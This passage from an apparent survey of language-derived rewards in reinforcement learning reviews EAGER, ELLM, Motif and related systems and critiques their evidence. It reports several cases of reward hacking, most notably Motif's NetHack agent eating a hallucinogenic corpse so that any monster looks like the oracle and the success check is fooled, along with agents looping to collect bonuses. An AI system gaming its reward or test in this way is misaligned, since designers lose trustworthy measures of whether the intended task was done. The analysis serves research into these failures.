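The bot's direct routes caused another problem, because an untrained agent wanders and a model that has seen only efficient episodes tends to output "no_answer" to everything the agent does. Carta and colleagues therefore replaced some of the bot's actions with random ones. They changed nothing in 45% of episodes, replaced each action with a probability of 0.1 in 35%, and used a probability of 0.4 or 0.8 in the remaining 20%. They then discarded the episodes that failed. On both tasks where they compared demonstrations with and without this change, agents learned faster with the model trained on the changed set.

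### Results in BabyAI

Carta and colleagues trained agents with PPO on four tasks, using four random seeds for each. They compared EAGER with ELLA, with PPO alone and with RIDE, which ignores language and rewards actions that have a large effect on the environment's state. By the end of training, EAGER performed better than ELLA on all the tasks they discuss, and it learned about as fast or faster on most. It beat RIDE clearly on the put-next and sequence tasks and slightly on the locked door task.

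On the put-next task, agents learned more slowly when the model could not output "no_answer". They also learned more slowly when a correct answer earned a fixed bonus regardless of the model's confidence.

The fullest figures are for Unlock-Medium, the task with the locked door. These are the average returns at the end of training, before the multiplication by 20:

| Method | Final return | Standard deviation |
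|---|---|---|
| EAGER | 0.8903 | 0.011 |
| ELLA | 0.8765 | 0.0006 |
| RIDE | 0.8761 | 0.0002 |
| PPO alone | 0.8747 | 0.0021 |

The return for opening the door on step N is 1 − 0.9 × N/128. If every episode succeeds, EAGER's average return of 0.8903 corresponds to about 15.6 steps and ELLA's 0.8765 to about 17.6, so EAGER opens the door about two steps sooner. A mixture of faster successes and a few failures could give the same averages. Carta and colleagues describe the other methods as stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although better ones exist.

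The reason EAGER helps on this task is less clear. The instruction "open the yellow door" produces two questions, whose answers are "yellow" and "door", and neither question concerns a key. The model's training episodes included doors that open without a key, but no locked ones. If the model answered only when the door opened, the bonuses would cancel on that step. Any help must have come from earlier answers, perhaps when the agent stood at the yellow door or picked up something yellow. ELLA's bonus for taking the right key is easier to interpret, though it depends on a type of instruction that a person had to choose.

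The difference between EAGER and ELLA is also less certain than the paper suggests. Carta and colleagues report a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻³¹ from Welch's t-test, which estimates how likely a difference at least this large would be if the two methods were equally good. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, had earlier written a guide to this test for reinforcement learning, and two of them are also authors of EAGER. In their account, one training run gives one measurement. With four runs per method, and assuming that the standard deviations in the table are across runs, the test statistic is

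t = (0.8903 − 0.8765) / √(0.011²/4 + 0.0006²/4) ≈ 2.5.

With about three degrees of freedom, this gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. The much smaller published value suggests that the test treated many measurements from the same runs as independent. EAGER may well be better on this task, but four runs do not establish that. As a warning, Colas and colleagues report getting a p-value of 0.031 when they compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm.

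### What the demonstrations are good for

EAGER needs thousands of successful episodes to train its answering model. Carta and colleagues tested whether an agent could instead learn the put-next task in one room by imitating such episodes. The agent completed no goals, although it moved around the right objects. A more advanced method for learning from recorded episodes also completed none, and it succeeded only 6% of the time on the much easier task of going to an object. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues found that imitation needs at least 244,000 demonstrations to learn the put-next task.

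This is good evidence that recognising relevant behaviour takes less data than producing it. An answering model can help an agent even when the demonstrations are not enough to train an imitator. It also generalises to new instructions. After Carta and colleagues trained it on sequence tasks, it answered 67% of questions correctly for goals missing from the training set, compared with 74% for goals in the set.

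Still, EAGER relies on demonstrations, which BabyAI's bot can generate because it can already do the tasks. Without such a bot, people would not have to choose subgoals, but they would have to collect successful episodes and match them with instructions. The four tasks here took 30,000 demonstrations.

BabyAI's language is also easy for this method because its instructions name their target objects by type and usually by colour. An instruction such as "tidy the room" would yield only one question, with "room" as the answer, and almost any episode might seem to fit it. Carta and colleagues say that instructions written by people would need more complex questions than masking can produce, and they leave this to later work.

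### Tasks with an order

Some instructions in the sequence task state an order, as in "put the blue key next to the red box before you open the grey door". EAGER's bonuses do not depend on that order, so an agent that opens the door first can still collect a bonus for every masked word. The word "before" remains in each question, so the question-answering model could in principle learn to output "no_answer" when the order is wrong. But its "no_answer" examples come from other goals drawn at random, and the task has so many possible instructions that these goals would almost never describe the same two tasks in reverse order.

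EAGER nevertheless did better than ELLA and RIDE here. Carta and colleagues describe how the lead changed over the course of training, counting in frames, or single time steps:

- Up to about 150 million frames, ELLA was ahead. The agent's episodes were short, and EAGER's model often could not answer.
- From 150 to 350 million frames, EAGER overtook ELLA as the episodes grew longer.
- From 350 to 650 million frames, both mostly completed the same goals, those in which neither part asks the agent to put one object next to another. These make up about half of all goals.
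- After 650 million frames, EAGER began to complete the harder goals too, while ELLA lagged.

They explain the last phase by saying that ELLA has to succeed at a hard goal before it can learn which low-level instructions are relevant to it, whereas EAGER has its questions from the start. That fits ELLA's problem with this task, where the agent rarely gets the same instruction twice.

The results do not show that ignoring order is harmless in general, because the task reward still depends on the order, and the agent could learn it from that reward once it was carrying out both parts. *RM-VLM* (2026) later measured the effect of not tracking completed steps on a different kind of reward. It uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to estimate an agent's progress from frames of an episode shown in random order. For the task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle",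 the estimates had a correlation of 0.54 with the true order of the frames. Estimating progress separately before and after the agent reached the triangle raised this to 0.99.

### How accurate the answers have to be

Carta and colleagues tested whether a poor answering model makes the agent learn badly. They saved the model at different stages of its training and used each version to reward a new agent on the put-next task. Agents had much the same learning curves as long as their version answered more than about 56% of the test questions correctly.

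The researchers also tracked the share of correct answers while the agents trained. At first, the weaker models gave more correct answers than the stronger ones. Their probabilities were spread more evenly over the possible words, so they often chose the right one by chance, while the stronger models output "no_answer", which earned the agents no reward. Yet agents learned the task faster with the stronger models.

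With the weaker models, the share of correct answers rose and then fell. Carta and colleagues explain that the agent first shifted towards behaviour that led the model to answer correctly, then gave this up as it learned to earn the task reward. For part of the training, the share of correct answers fell while success rose, so a designer who watched only the answers would have thought the agent was getting worse.

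Carta and colleagues also measured how uncertain the early answers were. Over 100 episodes of the put-next task, they counted how many attempts the model needed to find each word, starting from its first output other than "no_answer".

| Masked word | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| first adjective ("red") | 4.37 |
| first noun ("ball") | 2.55 |
| second adjective ("blue") | 1.69 |
| second noun ("box") | 1.25 |

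Carta and colleagues conclude that the model is less reliable on short, partial episodes. BabyAI has only six colours, so a program that named them at random would find the right one after 3.5 attempts on average if it never repeated a colour, and after six if it could. For the first adjective, the model was between the two. Since a wrong answer carries no penalty and the question stays open, the agent can earn the bonus for "red" after several wrong guesses that have little to do with what it is doing. The size of the bonus depends on the model's confidence, which limits the damage if its confidence is low when it guesses.

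### Does the training data prevent reward hacking?

Carta and colleagues write that training the answering model on successful episodes "prevents reward hacking". They reason that if an agent met the subgoals one by one without doing anything that resembled the whole task, the model would return "no_answer" and the agent would get no bonus.

As evidence, EAGER reports a manual check of about 100 episodes in which the model could have guessed the answer. For example, when the goal is "pick up the red ball then pick up the red ball", the unmasked half of the sentence reveals the answer. The model did not guess correctly at the very beginning of any of these episodes.

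This is useful but limited evidence against one kind of failure. Even if the episodes were a random sample, finding no failures in 100 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. An agent in training goes through far more than 100 episodes, and it tends to repeat whatever earns reward. The check also covered only guesses at the start, so it could not rule out a lucky guess on step 10, which seems to have been fairly common, judging by the figures for the first adjective.

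A more basic problem is that the demonstrations come from a bot, sometimes with random actions mixed in, and none show an agent trying to get the right answers from the model. Carta and colleagues do not retrain the model while the agent learns, so if the agent found some odd behaviour that produced the right answers, nothing would correct the model.

The paper's own test of neutralisation also counts against the claim. Without neutralisation, the agent learned faster but settled on a worse policy. Carta and colleagues attribute the worse policy to the influence of the intrinsic reward. Training the answering model on successful episodes was evidently not enough to keep the two rewards aligned.

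This could happen even if the model never answers wrongly. Suppose the agent can deliver the red ball on step 15, by a route that leaves one question unanswered, or on step 20, by a route on which the model also answers that question with a probability of 0.8. The five extra steps lower the discounted task reward by 1.33. With λ at 2.4, the extra bonus is worth 1.57, so the agent does better with the slower route, an incentive that neutralisation removes.

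EAGER therefore relies on neutralisation to protect the ranking of successful episodes. Failed episodes keep their bonuses, so for these the designer has to depend on the model and the size of λ. On Unlock-Medium, λ is 4.8 and there are two questions, so a failed episode could earn almost as much as opening the door on step 40 if the model answered both early and with full confidence. The published curves show the task reward, so it is hard to tell from them whether agents ever exploited this.

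The paper gives one reason to think that agents did not learn, on a large scale, to act just to earn rewards from the answering model. Carta and colleagues plotted the average paths of trained agents in five randomly chosen rooms. Agents trained with EAGER kept to a smaller area and returned to the same cells less often than those trained with ELLA. Agents seeking the rewards for their own sake would probably have wandered more and revisited more cells.

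Adding a second intrinsic reward made EAGER less dependable. When Carta and colleagues combined it with RIDE, results improved on the locked door task but worsened on both put-next tasks. They also had to set both weights by trial and error, because the limit on λ assumes that EAGER's bonuses are the only reward in a failed episode. Preventing reward hacking is still an unsolved problem for rewards derived from language, and *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists verification against it among the field's remaining challenges.

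### Rewards for any change in the answers

A question can also produce a reward without having anything to do with the goal. Kaur, Jiang and Liang (2021), in *Ask & Explore*, reward an agent whenever its action changes the answer to a question about the scene. At each step, the agent has n questions, and its intrinsic reward is the number of them whose answers differ before and after the action:

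r_t = Σ 1[A(s_t, q_k) ≠ A(s_{t+1}, q_k)].

Here A(s, q) is the answer to question q in state s, and the bracket is 1 if the answers differ and 0 otherwise.

The environment is a simulated table with five coloured balls that the agent can push around. One of the questions might be "Are there any blue spheres behind the cyan ball?" If the agent pushes the blue ball behind the cyan one, the answer changes from no to yes and the agent earns a reward of 1. Pushing the ball back changes the answer again and earns another 1. This is the same loop as picking up and dropping the red ball. Kaur and colleagues knew of this risk, so they replace a question once its answer has changed in more than a set share of the steps on which it was in use. With the threshold at 60%, an agent could still change the answer on half the steps indefinitely.

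The experiments tested the method on two tasks, with three runs on each. In the harder task, the agent had to line up the five balls in a given order of colours and received a reward of 10 only when it finished. PPO alone and two well-known novelty methods made little progress, while the agent with one question per step did much better. In the easier task, the agent only had to create one spatial relation between two balls, and PPO alone outperformed every method with an intrinsic reward.

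A reward for changed answers can help when the task reward is very rare, because it steers the agent towards moving objects relative to one another, which the ordering task requires. But without the task reward, no agent solved that task. Asking more questions per step did not help either. Kaur and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to score highly on both rewards at once. The agent has to leave a finished row of balls as it is to complete the task, but it earns the intrinsic reward by disturbing the row.

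Guo, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Improve the efficiency of deep reinforcement learning through semantic exploration*, cite EAGER among earlier uses of questions, but build on *Ask & Explore*. They train a classifier to pick, from 256 questions, the one whose answer the agent is most likely to change in its current state. Over three runs on a task of arranging balls, their agent succeeded more often than with the original method or with PPO alone. Its intrinsic reward started high and declined during training. Guo and colleagues see this decline as a healthy move from exploring to using what the agent has learned. It also means that, again, the intrinsic reward did not indicate the success rate.

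The classifier selects for change, regardless of the goal. In the grid world, such a system might reward the agent for moving the green key from the left of the blue box to its right. EAGER would have a question about the green key only if the instruction contained those words. Its rewards are tied to the goal because its questions come from the instruction and the answers must be correct. *Ask & Explore* has neither constraint, and it also adds its bonuses to the task reward without deducting them later. It is closer to the novelty methods, and uses language to determine which changes count as new.

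### Asking a general-purpose model

EAGER's need for demonstrations looks less serious now that vision-language models can answer questions about images without training on the task. *Agentic Robot* (2025) describes a system that splits each subgoal into a verb, an object and a location and builds a yes-or-no question from them. A vision-language model receives the question with recent camera images, and the system treats the subgoal as complete if the reply begins with "Yes". The system uses the answer to check the robot's progress, not as a reward. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses such a model, without further training, to verify success while an agent learns by reinforcement learning. Its stated reason is that trained reward models usually need large robot datasets and many constructed examples of failure. EAGER similarly needs demonstrations and mismatched questions.

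Yes-or-no questions protect less against guessing than EAGER's questions, which leave out a word that the model has to produce. "Is the red ball next to the blue box?" already contains the whole description, so a model biased toward answering "yes" will reward the agent even when the ball is not next to the box.

In other recent work, the agent asks the questions and someone else answers. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trains agents to find an object that the instruction may not fully identify. A language model lists the useful questions and required subgoals in advance, and the agent is rewarded for asking those questions and completing those subgoals. If a task calls for three questions, the agent receives about 0.33 for each relevant one and nothing for further questions. Without this cap, an agent could keep asking questions to collect more reward,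 a problem EAGER prevents by removing answered questions.

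## Subgoals and preferences supplied by a language model: ELLM and Motif

ELLM and Motif, two systems from 2023, decide what to reward using general knowledge that a large language model has learned from its training text, such as the fact that a key opens a door. ELLA and EAGER start without this knowledge. ELLA has to learn it from successful episodes, and EAGER has no question about a key unless the instruction mentions one.

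Du and colleagues built ELLM (Exploring with LLMs) for agents that have no task yet. Its goals are based on the agent's current state. Because there is no instruction to break into parts, they are subgoals only in the sense that they may help with a later task. Motif's language model works from a general description of good play in a computer game, and Motif's reward can be added to a particular task's reward.

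### From a scene to a reward

The main test world for ELLM is Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and fights monsters. At each time step, ELLM goes through the following steps:

1. A program called the state captioner describes what the agent sees and carries, for example "You see water, grass, cow, and diamond."
2. Codex, a language model from OpenAI, receives this description with a list of valid verbs, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" It returns suggestions such as "drink water" and "attack cow".
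3. ELLM removes any suggestion that the agent has already carried out in the same episode.
4. The agent acts, and a second program, the transition captioner, describes the action in words.
5. A smaller language model turns this description and each remaining suggestion into vectors, and ELLM compares them.

The comparison uses cosine similarity. If E(c) is the vector for the description of the action and E(g) the vector for a suggested goal, then

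Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖).

This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With k suggestions, the reward is the highest similarity, provided it exceeds a threshold T:

r = maxᵢ Δ(c, gᵢ) if this is above T, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent drinks and the description is "drink water". If "drink water" is among the goals, the similarity is 1 and so is the reward. If the language model had instead written "take a sip from the lake", the similarity might be 0.7, and the agent would earn 0.7 if that exceeds the threshold T and nothing otherwise. A low threshold accepts more ways of wording the same goal, but it also accepts different goals with similar wording.

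Du and colleagues found that without step 3, which guards against loops, ELLM's agent learned to repeat a small set of easy goals. They also store and reuse the language model's answers, since the queries for a training run of five million steps would otherwise take 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars.

### What the language model suggests

Crafter normally has a "do" action, which means "attack" in front of a zombie and "eat" in front of a plant. Du and colleagues replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260. The agent could now try nonsensical actions, such as drinking a furnace, so common sense could rule out many more actions than before.

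They sorted the suggested goals into four types, and did the same for the goals that earned the agent a reward:

| Type of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the context | make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | make path | 5.0% | 0% |

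The agent cannot complete impossible goals and can rarely complete goals that are wrong for the context, so it is almost never rewarded for either kind. Goals that go against common sense make up twice as large a share of the rewarded goals as of the suggested ones. ELLM counts a goal as achieved if the agent attempts the action in front of the right object, so the agent earns a reward for trying to mine grass, even though doing so is pointless.

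Some of the common sense also came from the researchers. The agent earned rewards for 21 different actions. Ten of these were sensible, and six of those ten appear in the prompt's worked examples. Du and colleagues therefore tried a prompt with longer instructions and only two example goals. The share of sensible suggestions fell to 34.1%, and 54.8% of the rewarded goals went against common sense, yet the agents explored about as well as before. This is probably because the agent can earn each goal's reward only once per episode, so a senseless goal wastes a few steps but leaves the other rewards available.

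Omitted subgoals can do more harm. Codex's suggestions never included making a wood pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone, so ELLM never rewarded that step.

### Exploration and later tasks in Crafter

Crafter has no single main task, but it keeps a list of achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. Without any task reward, ELLM's agents unlocked about 6 achievements per episode on average, compared with fewer than 3 for methods that reward novelty and 9 for agents with hand-coded rewards for exactly the sensible goals. ELLM had no access to the list of achievements, so these results are good evidence that general knowledge can guide exploration better than novelty, at least in a game whose useful actions are the ones people would expect.

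Du and colleagues then gave the agents seven tasks, such as placing a crafting table or chopping four trees in a row. Continuing to train the same agents on the task reward worked badly for every method, and many agents stopped moving around to interact with objects. The researchers suspect that the agents' usual actions suddenly earned much less reward, so training made those actions less likely.

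Training a new agent and letting the old one choose half of its exploratory actions worked better. With this approach, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks. The version that did best on average takes goals as input, and Du and colleagues themselves gave it the sequence of subgoals each task requires. Every method failed at mining stone until the researchers added a reward for each step on the way.

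ELLM's agents earn the intrinsic reward before the task reward, so it cannot make a bad policy optimal for the later task. It can still teach habits that don't suit the task. The rule against rewarding the same goal twice prevents the agent from repeating a goal in a loop to collect reward, but it also gives the agent no reason to chop a second tree.

In these experiments, the captions came from the simulator's record of the game. Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on 847 descriptions by people and 900 synthetic ones. It missed 11% of achievements on average, but false positives, or rewards for subgoals the agent had not met, were more common. For example, an agent that chopped a tree was also likely to earn the reward for chopping grass. Exploration suffered somewhat but remained fairly good. Detectors that compare camera images directly with a goal can make similar errors.

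### Tidying rooms in Housekeep

Housekeep is a simulated house in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where surveyed people said they belong. Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects each. They asked a language model whether each object should go in each location, and accepted the pair if "Yes" was more probable than "No". The robot earned a reward for picking up an object that was not in an accepted location, and another for putting it in one.

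The language model rejected 88% to 94% of the wrong locations. It accepted 86% and 88% of the right ones in the first two rooms, but only 50% and 67% in the other two. Before any training on the true locations, ELLM placed more objects correctly than the other methods in three of the four rooms. Its success rate was much higher in the first two, where the language model had accepted more of the right locations.

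This suggests that better subgoals lead to more task success, although there were only four rooms and they may differ in difficulty. In Crafter, the prompt with fewer sensible suggestions did no harm. Poor suggestions do more harm in Housekeep because each object has only a few right locations. If the language model rejects them all, the robot gets no reward for putting the object where it belongs.

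### Goals that an agent chooses for itself

Research on agents that set their own goals predates ELLM. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch et al., 2020) describes IMAGINE, in which an agent recombines descriptions of its past behaviour into new goals, so that "grasp green tree" can lead to "grow green tree". *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas and Teodorescu, 2023) uses a language model to describe what an agent has achieved, propose harder goals made of subgoals it has already mastered, and supply the rewards.

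A sensible goal can still be a poor choice for practice, because the agent may have mastered it already or may be unable to make any headway. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, choose goals by learning progress, the change in the agent's chance of success. A language model with a small extra network reads a goal g and predicts the probability C(g) that the agent will achieve it. The system keeps earlier versions of this predictor and computes

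progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|.

If the predicted success rate for a goal has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, its progress is 0.3. A mastered goal that stays at 0.95 and an impossible one that stays at 0 both have a progress of 0. Progress is the absolute value of the change, so the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. The agent picks most of its goals with probabilities proportional to progress and the rest at random. MAGELLAN only affects which goals the agent practises. The reward is still 1 or 0, and the environment determines whether the agent has achieved the goal.

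Gaven and colleagues tested this in a text-based world where the agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. They used 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible with the objects present and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, the hardest type. MAGELLAN was the only method to reach a 90% success rate on every type of goal without expert-defined goal groups. A method that was given these groups learned faster because it could set aside all the impossible goals at once.

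MAGELLAN also predicted success rates on goals absent from training, with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. Its average error for growing carnivores was higher, at 0.30. Gaven and colleagues used a small language model in a carefully controlled world, and they advise against generalising the results to real-world settings.

### Motif's reward from pairs of messages

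ELLM queries a language model while the agent acts. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) instead query the language model beforehand and use its answers to train a separate reward function, which is much faster to run. They tested this in NetHack, a computer game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. The layout changes with every game, and the player has only one life. About 10% to 20% of screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!"

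Motif's training has three stages. In the first, Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compares 500,000 pairs of messages. The prompt instructs it to recall information about NetHack and analyse both messages before choosing one. The prompt also includes the hint "Prefer agents that maximize the score in the game", followed by examples such as killing monsters and going down the stairs. Llama 2 can decline to choose.

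In the second stage, a neural network learns to give each message a number r_φ that agrees with these choices. The probability that it assigns to one observation being better than another is

P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = exp(r_φ(o₁)) / (exp(r_φ(o₁)) + exp(r_φ(o₂))).

Let y be 1 or 2 if the language model chose that message, and ∅ if it chose neither. The network's parameters φ minimise the loss

L(φ) = −E[ 1(y = 1) log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + 1(y = 2) log P(o₂ ≻ o₁) + 1(y = ∅) log √(P(o₁ ≻ o₂) P(o₂ ≻ o₁)) ].

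Here 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all pairs.

For example, suppose the network gives 1 to "The door opens." and −1 to "It's solid stone." The probability that the first message is better is 0.88. If the language model chose the first message, the loss for this pair is 0.13, and if it chose the second, the loss is 2.13. If it chose neither, the loss is 1.13, and training moves the two numbers closer together until the loss reaches its minimum of 0.69.

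In the third stage, an agent learns to play with PPO, using the intrinsic reward alone or adding it to the task reward. Before that, Klissarov and colleagues adjust the network's output:

r_int = 1(r_φ ≥ ε) × r_φ / N^β.

The threshold ε is the median, so half of the values become zero. This removes noise from weak or mistaken preferences. N is the number of times the same message has appeared in the episode, and β is 3. If N includes the current appearance, the second appearance earns 1/8 of the original reward and the third earns 1/27. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … stays below about 1.2, so repeating a message forever adds only about a fifth to its first reward. Under the same rule, the agent that picked up the red ball 48 times would have earned 0.12 instead of 4.8.

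The counts were essential because, without them, the agent looped endlessly, trying to use armour and weapons that it had no actions for. But they don't make the reward policy-invariant, because Motif uses neither potential-based shaping nor neutralisation.

### Results in NetHack

An agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. An agent trained on both did better still. Adding novelty rewards to the score did not significantly improve performance.

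No policy can score higher than the optimal one, so the result is about which policies training can find. The agent trained on the score went down the stairs as fast as it could, collecting points for each new level and for gold, and reached dangerous monsters before it was strong enough to fight them. The agent trained on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. In this case, more intrinsic reward went with more success at the game.

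The messages with the highest rewards help to explain this. They include messages about opening a door, moving a boulder out of the way, finding a hidden passage and descending the stairs. An agent rewarded only for points or treasure has to learn that an open door often leads to them, whereas Motif rewards the agent for opening the door. The reward function is far from perfect, though. "It's a wall." is also among the messages with the highest rewards, and Klissarov and colleagues noticed a general bias towards longer messages.

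Motif also benefited from information about the score. Its messages came from agents that had trained for a billion steps to maximise the score, and its prompt named several ways to earn points. The agent still played well without these hints in the prompt, but less well than with them.

Three further tasks give the agent a reward of 50 for reaching the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon. On the easiest, Motif learned faster than the other methods, but an agent with a novelty reward ended up with a higher success rate. According to the main text, only Motif had any success on the two harder tasks, but an appendix reports that some other methods also made gains on the fourth-level task when they had the task reward. Motif made progress on both of the harder tasks without the task reward, and more with it.

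### Finding the oracle by hallucinating

The hardest task is to find the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level in one branch of the dungeon. The agent receives a reward of 50 for finding the oracle and nothing otherwise. With Motif's reward added to this reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes. Klissarov and colleagues write that nobody had previously made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

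The agent almost never went past the first level. It stayed alive for thousands of steps until it found a yellow mould, a monster whose corpse is hallucinogenic, then killed and ate it. While the agent was hallucinating, monsters appeared as other characters from the game, and their appearance kept changing. The agent then found a monster and stood near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived long enough, the monster would eventually look like the oracle. The program that decides whether the task is complete only checks whether a nearby character appears to be the oracle, so it recorded a success.

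The 30% figure is therefore the rate at which the agent passed this test. The agent spent nearly all its time several dungeon levels above the real oracle, so it must have almost never found the real oracle, and even a plot of the task reward was misleading here.

To see whether Motif could help with the intended task, Klissarov and colleagues changed the test to count a success only if the agent is not hallucinating. Motif still found the oracle in some episodes, but less often than under the original test. This result is better evidence of progress than the 30%, though the paper shows it only as a curve and does not state the number.

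### Why two reasonable rewards combined badly

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. An agent trained on either reward alone behaves acceptably, but training on both together produces unwanted behaviour.

An agent that has only the task reward almost never survives long enough to find the oracle, or to kill a yellow mould and eat it. It therefore has no successes of either kind to learn from, and the flaw in the test has no effect.

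An agent trained only on Motif's reward learns to fight and survive. It probably also learns to eat corpses, since messages offering a corpse to eat are among the most highly rewarded. It may hallucinate occasionally, but it gets no reward for standing next to a monster that looks like the oracle.

The agent with both rewards has the skills and a reason to use them this way. Suppose, early in training, it sees a hallucinated oracle in one episode out of 500 and reaches the real one in one out of 50,000. These numbers are invented, but the real oracle is certainly much harder to reach. Training would then produce 100 false successes for every true one, all with the same reward, and would reinforce the behaviour that led to the false ones.

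Making the intrinsic reward smaller relative to the task reward would not have removed the incentive. Klissarov and colleagues already multiply the task reward by 10 and the intrinsic reward by 0.1, so a success adds 500 and a message two standard deviations above the average adds at most 0.2. Neutralisation or potential-based shaping would not have helped either, because the agent receives the task reward even for a hallucinated oracle.

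The reward hacking in this case exploits the task reward, unlike that of the agent that kept picking up the red ball, which exploited the bonus. Describing both rewards as aligned on their own is therefore somewhat generous. Although the name describes how the behaviour came about, the fault was in the task reward's test for success. That reward seemed harmless only because no agent was skilled enough to exploit it, and a better learning algorithm might have found the same trick without Motif.

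### The wording of the prompt

The intrinsic reward still influenced how the agent learned to pass the test. Klissarov and colleagues reworded Motif's prompt without changing its meaning much. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages" and asked the language model to comment on its uncertainty. With this prompt, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle.

The same rewording made no significant difference to the game score. The agent can get a high score in many ways, so small changes in the preferences may average out. The oracle task has very few solutions, and a small change can determine which one the agent discovers first. A designer could hardly have predicted these different effects from the two prompts.

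Larger changes to the prompt had more predictable effects. When the prompt included a preference for gold, the agent collected 106% more gold than with a prompt that included no preference. A preference for combat increased the number of monsters killed by 150%, and a preference for descent increased the number of levels descended by 17%. As a side effect, the combat prompt produced a reward function that encouraged attacks on the player's pet, which the default version had rated among the worst events.

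Klissarov and colleagues also compared language models of three sizes. Agents reached the third level more often with the larger models, and they succeeded most consistently on the oracle task with the largest. But that version of the oracle task accepts a hallucination, so the result may partly reflect that the largest model's preferences made the agent more likely to exploit the test.

### Learning the reward while the agent plays

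Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, object that Motif needs a varied collection of messages before it can start. Such a collection usually comes from agents that already have a reward they can learn from, but intrinsic rewards are meant for tasks that lack such a reward. Their system, ONI, instead collects messages from the agent as it learns and sends them to a language model on another computer. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) also contains a version of Motif's NetHack prompt for training a reward model online.

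The agent plays about 30,000 steps per second, far too many for a language model to judge. ONI's language model labels the most recent messages first and gets through about 810,000 during a run of two billion steps. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning its answers into a reward:

- A table stores whether each message is helpful for the task, and a message without a label earns nothing.
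- A classifier learns from these labels and can also judge new messages.
- A ranking model learns from pairs of messages, as in Motif.

The classifier did slightly better than the table, and the ranking model did not clearly improve on the classifier. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels, the table's performance dropped sharply but the classifier's did not.

With the classifier, ONI matched Motif on the game score and on reaching the third and fourth levels, without the extra billion steps of data. Motif did better on the oracle task. Zheng and colleagues used the original version of that task, although they knew agents could exploit it, so the comparison does not show which system is better at finding the real oracle.

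Zheng and colleagues also compared ONI with a simplified version of ELLM. Calling a language model for every observation would have been too slow, so this version compares each message with a fixed goal using vectors for the individual words. It performed nearly as well as ONI on the standard tasks. They then gave both systems two opposite goals: to collect gold without killing monsters, and to kill monsters without collecting gold. The two goals use almost the same words, and the simplified ELLM's two agents behaved almost identically. ONI's agents concentrated on gold under the first goal and on fighting under the second.

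## Rewards from matching observations to instructions, and the cost of false positives

A vision-language model can provide rewards by scoring how well an image or video matches an instruction, so the designer does not need a simulator that describes each state in words. The score is used to detect whether the agent has completed the instruction. However, it can confuse different goals, much as the simplified version of ELLM did, and researchers disagree about whether it is accurate enough to train an agent.

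### Scoring an image against an instruction

Most of these systems use CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Its image encoder f turns an image o into a vector, and its text encoder g turns a sentence l into another vector. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. The simplest reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, the measure that ELLM applies to captions.

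This score is coarse. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) plotted it over an expert's run of a simulated task in which a robot presses a button from above, and found that it did not rise reliably with progress. When they used the score to train a robot arm to open a door, the arm moved its gripper to where it would be after the door had opened, without touching the handle, and never succeeded during training.

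Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compare the goal with other goals instead of using the raw similarity. With all vectors scaled to length 1, they compute

p(o, l) = exp(f(o) · g(l) / τ) / Σ exp(f(o) · g(l') / τ),

where the sum runs over the goal l and a fixed sample of other goals l'. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The reward is 1 if p(o, l) exceeds a threshold β, and 0 otherwise.

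Suppose the goal is "put the red ball next to the blue box", τ is 0.02 and β is 0.8. The agent is holding the red ball, with the blue box in view on the far side of the room. The image has a similarity of 0.26 to the goal, 0.18 to "open the yellow door" and 0.19 to "pick up the green key" (made-up numbers). If these are the only alternatives, the goal gets a probability of

1 / (1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻³·⁵) ≈ 0.95,

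and the agent receives the full reward for half of the task. Now replace the green key with "pick up the red ball", at a similarity of 0.28. The probability drops to 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴ + e) ≈ 0.27, and the agent receives nothing. The method therefore rejects a partial match only if the list of alternatives contains a better description of it.

### From several sentences to a series of rewards

A longer task may come with a list of instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder" followed by "walk to the right side of the conveyor belt". *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how earlier systems handle such a list. A pointer marks the current instruction. At each step, the model scores the agent's behaviour against that instruction alone, and the agent receives the score as a reward. Once the rewards for that instruction add up to 2.0, the pointer moves to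 the next one.

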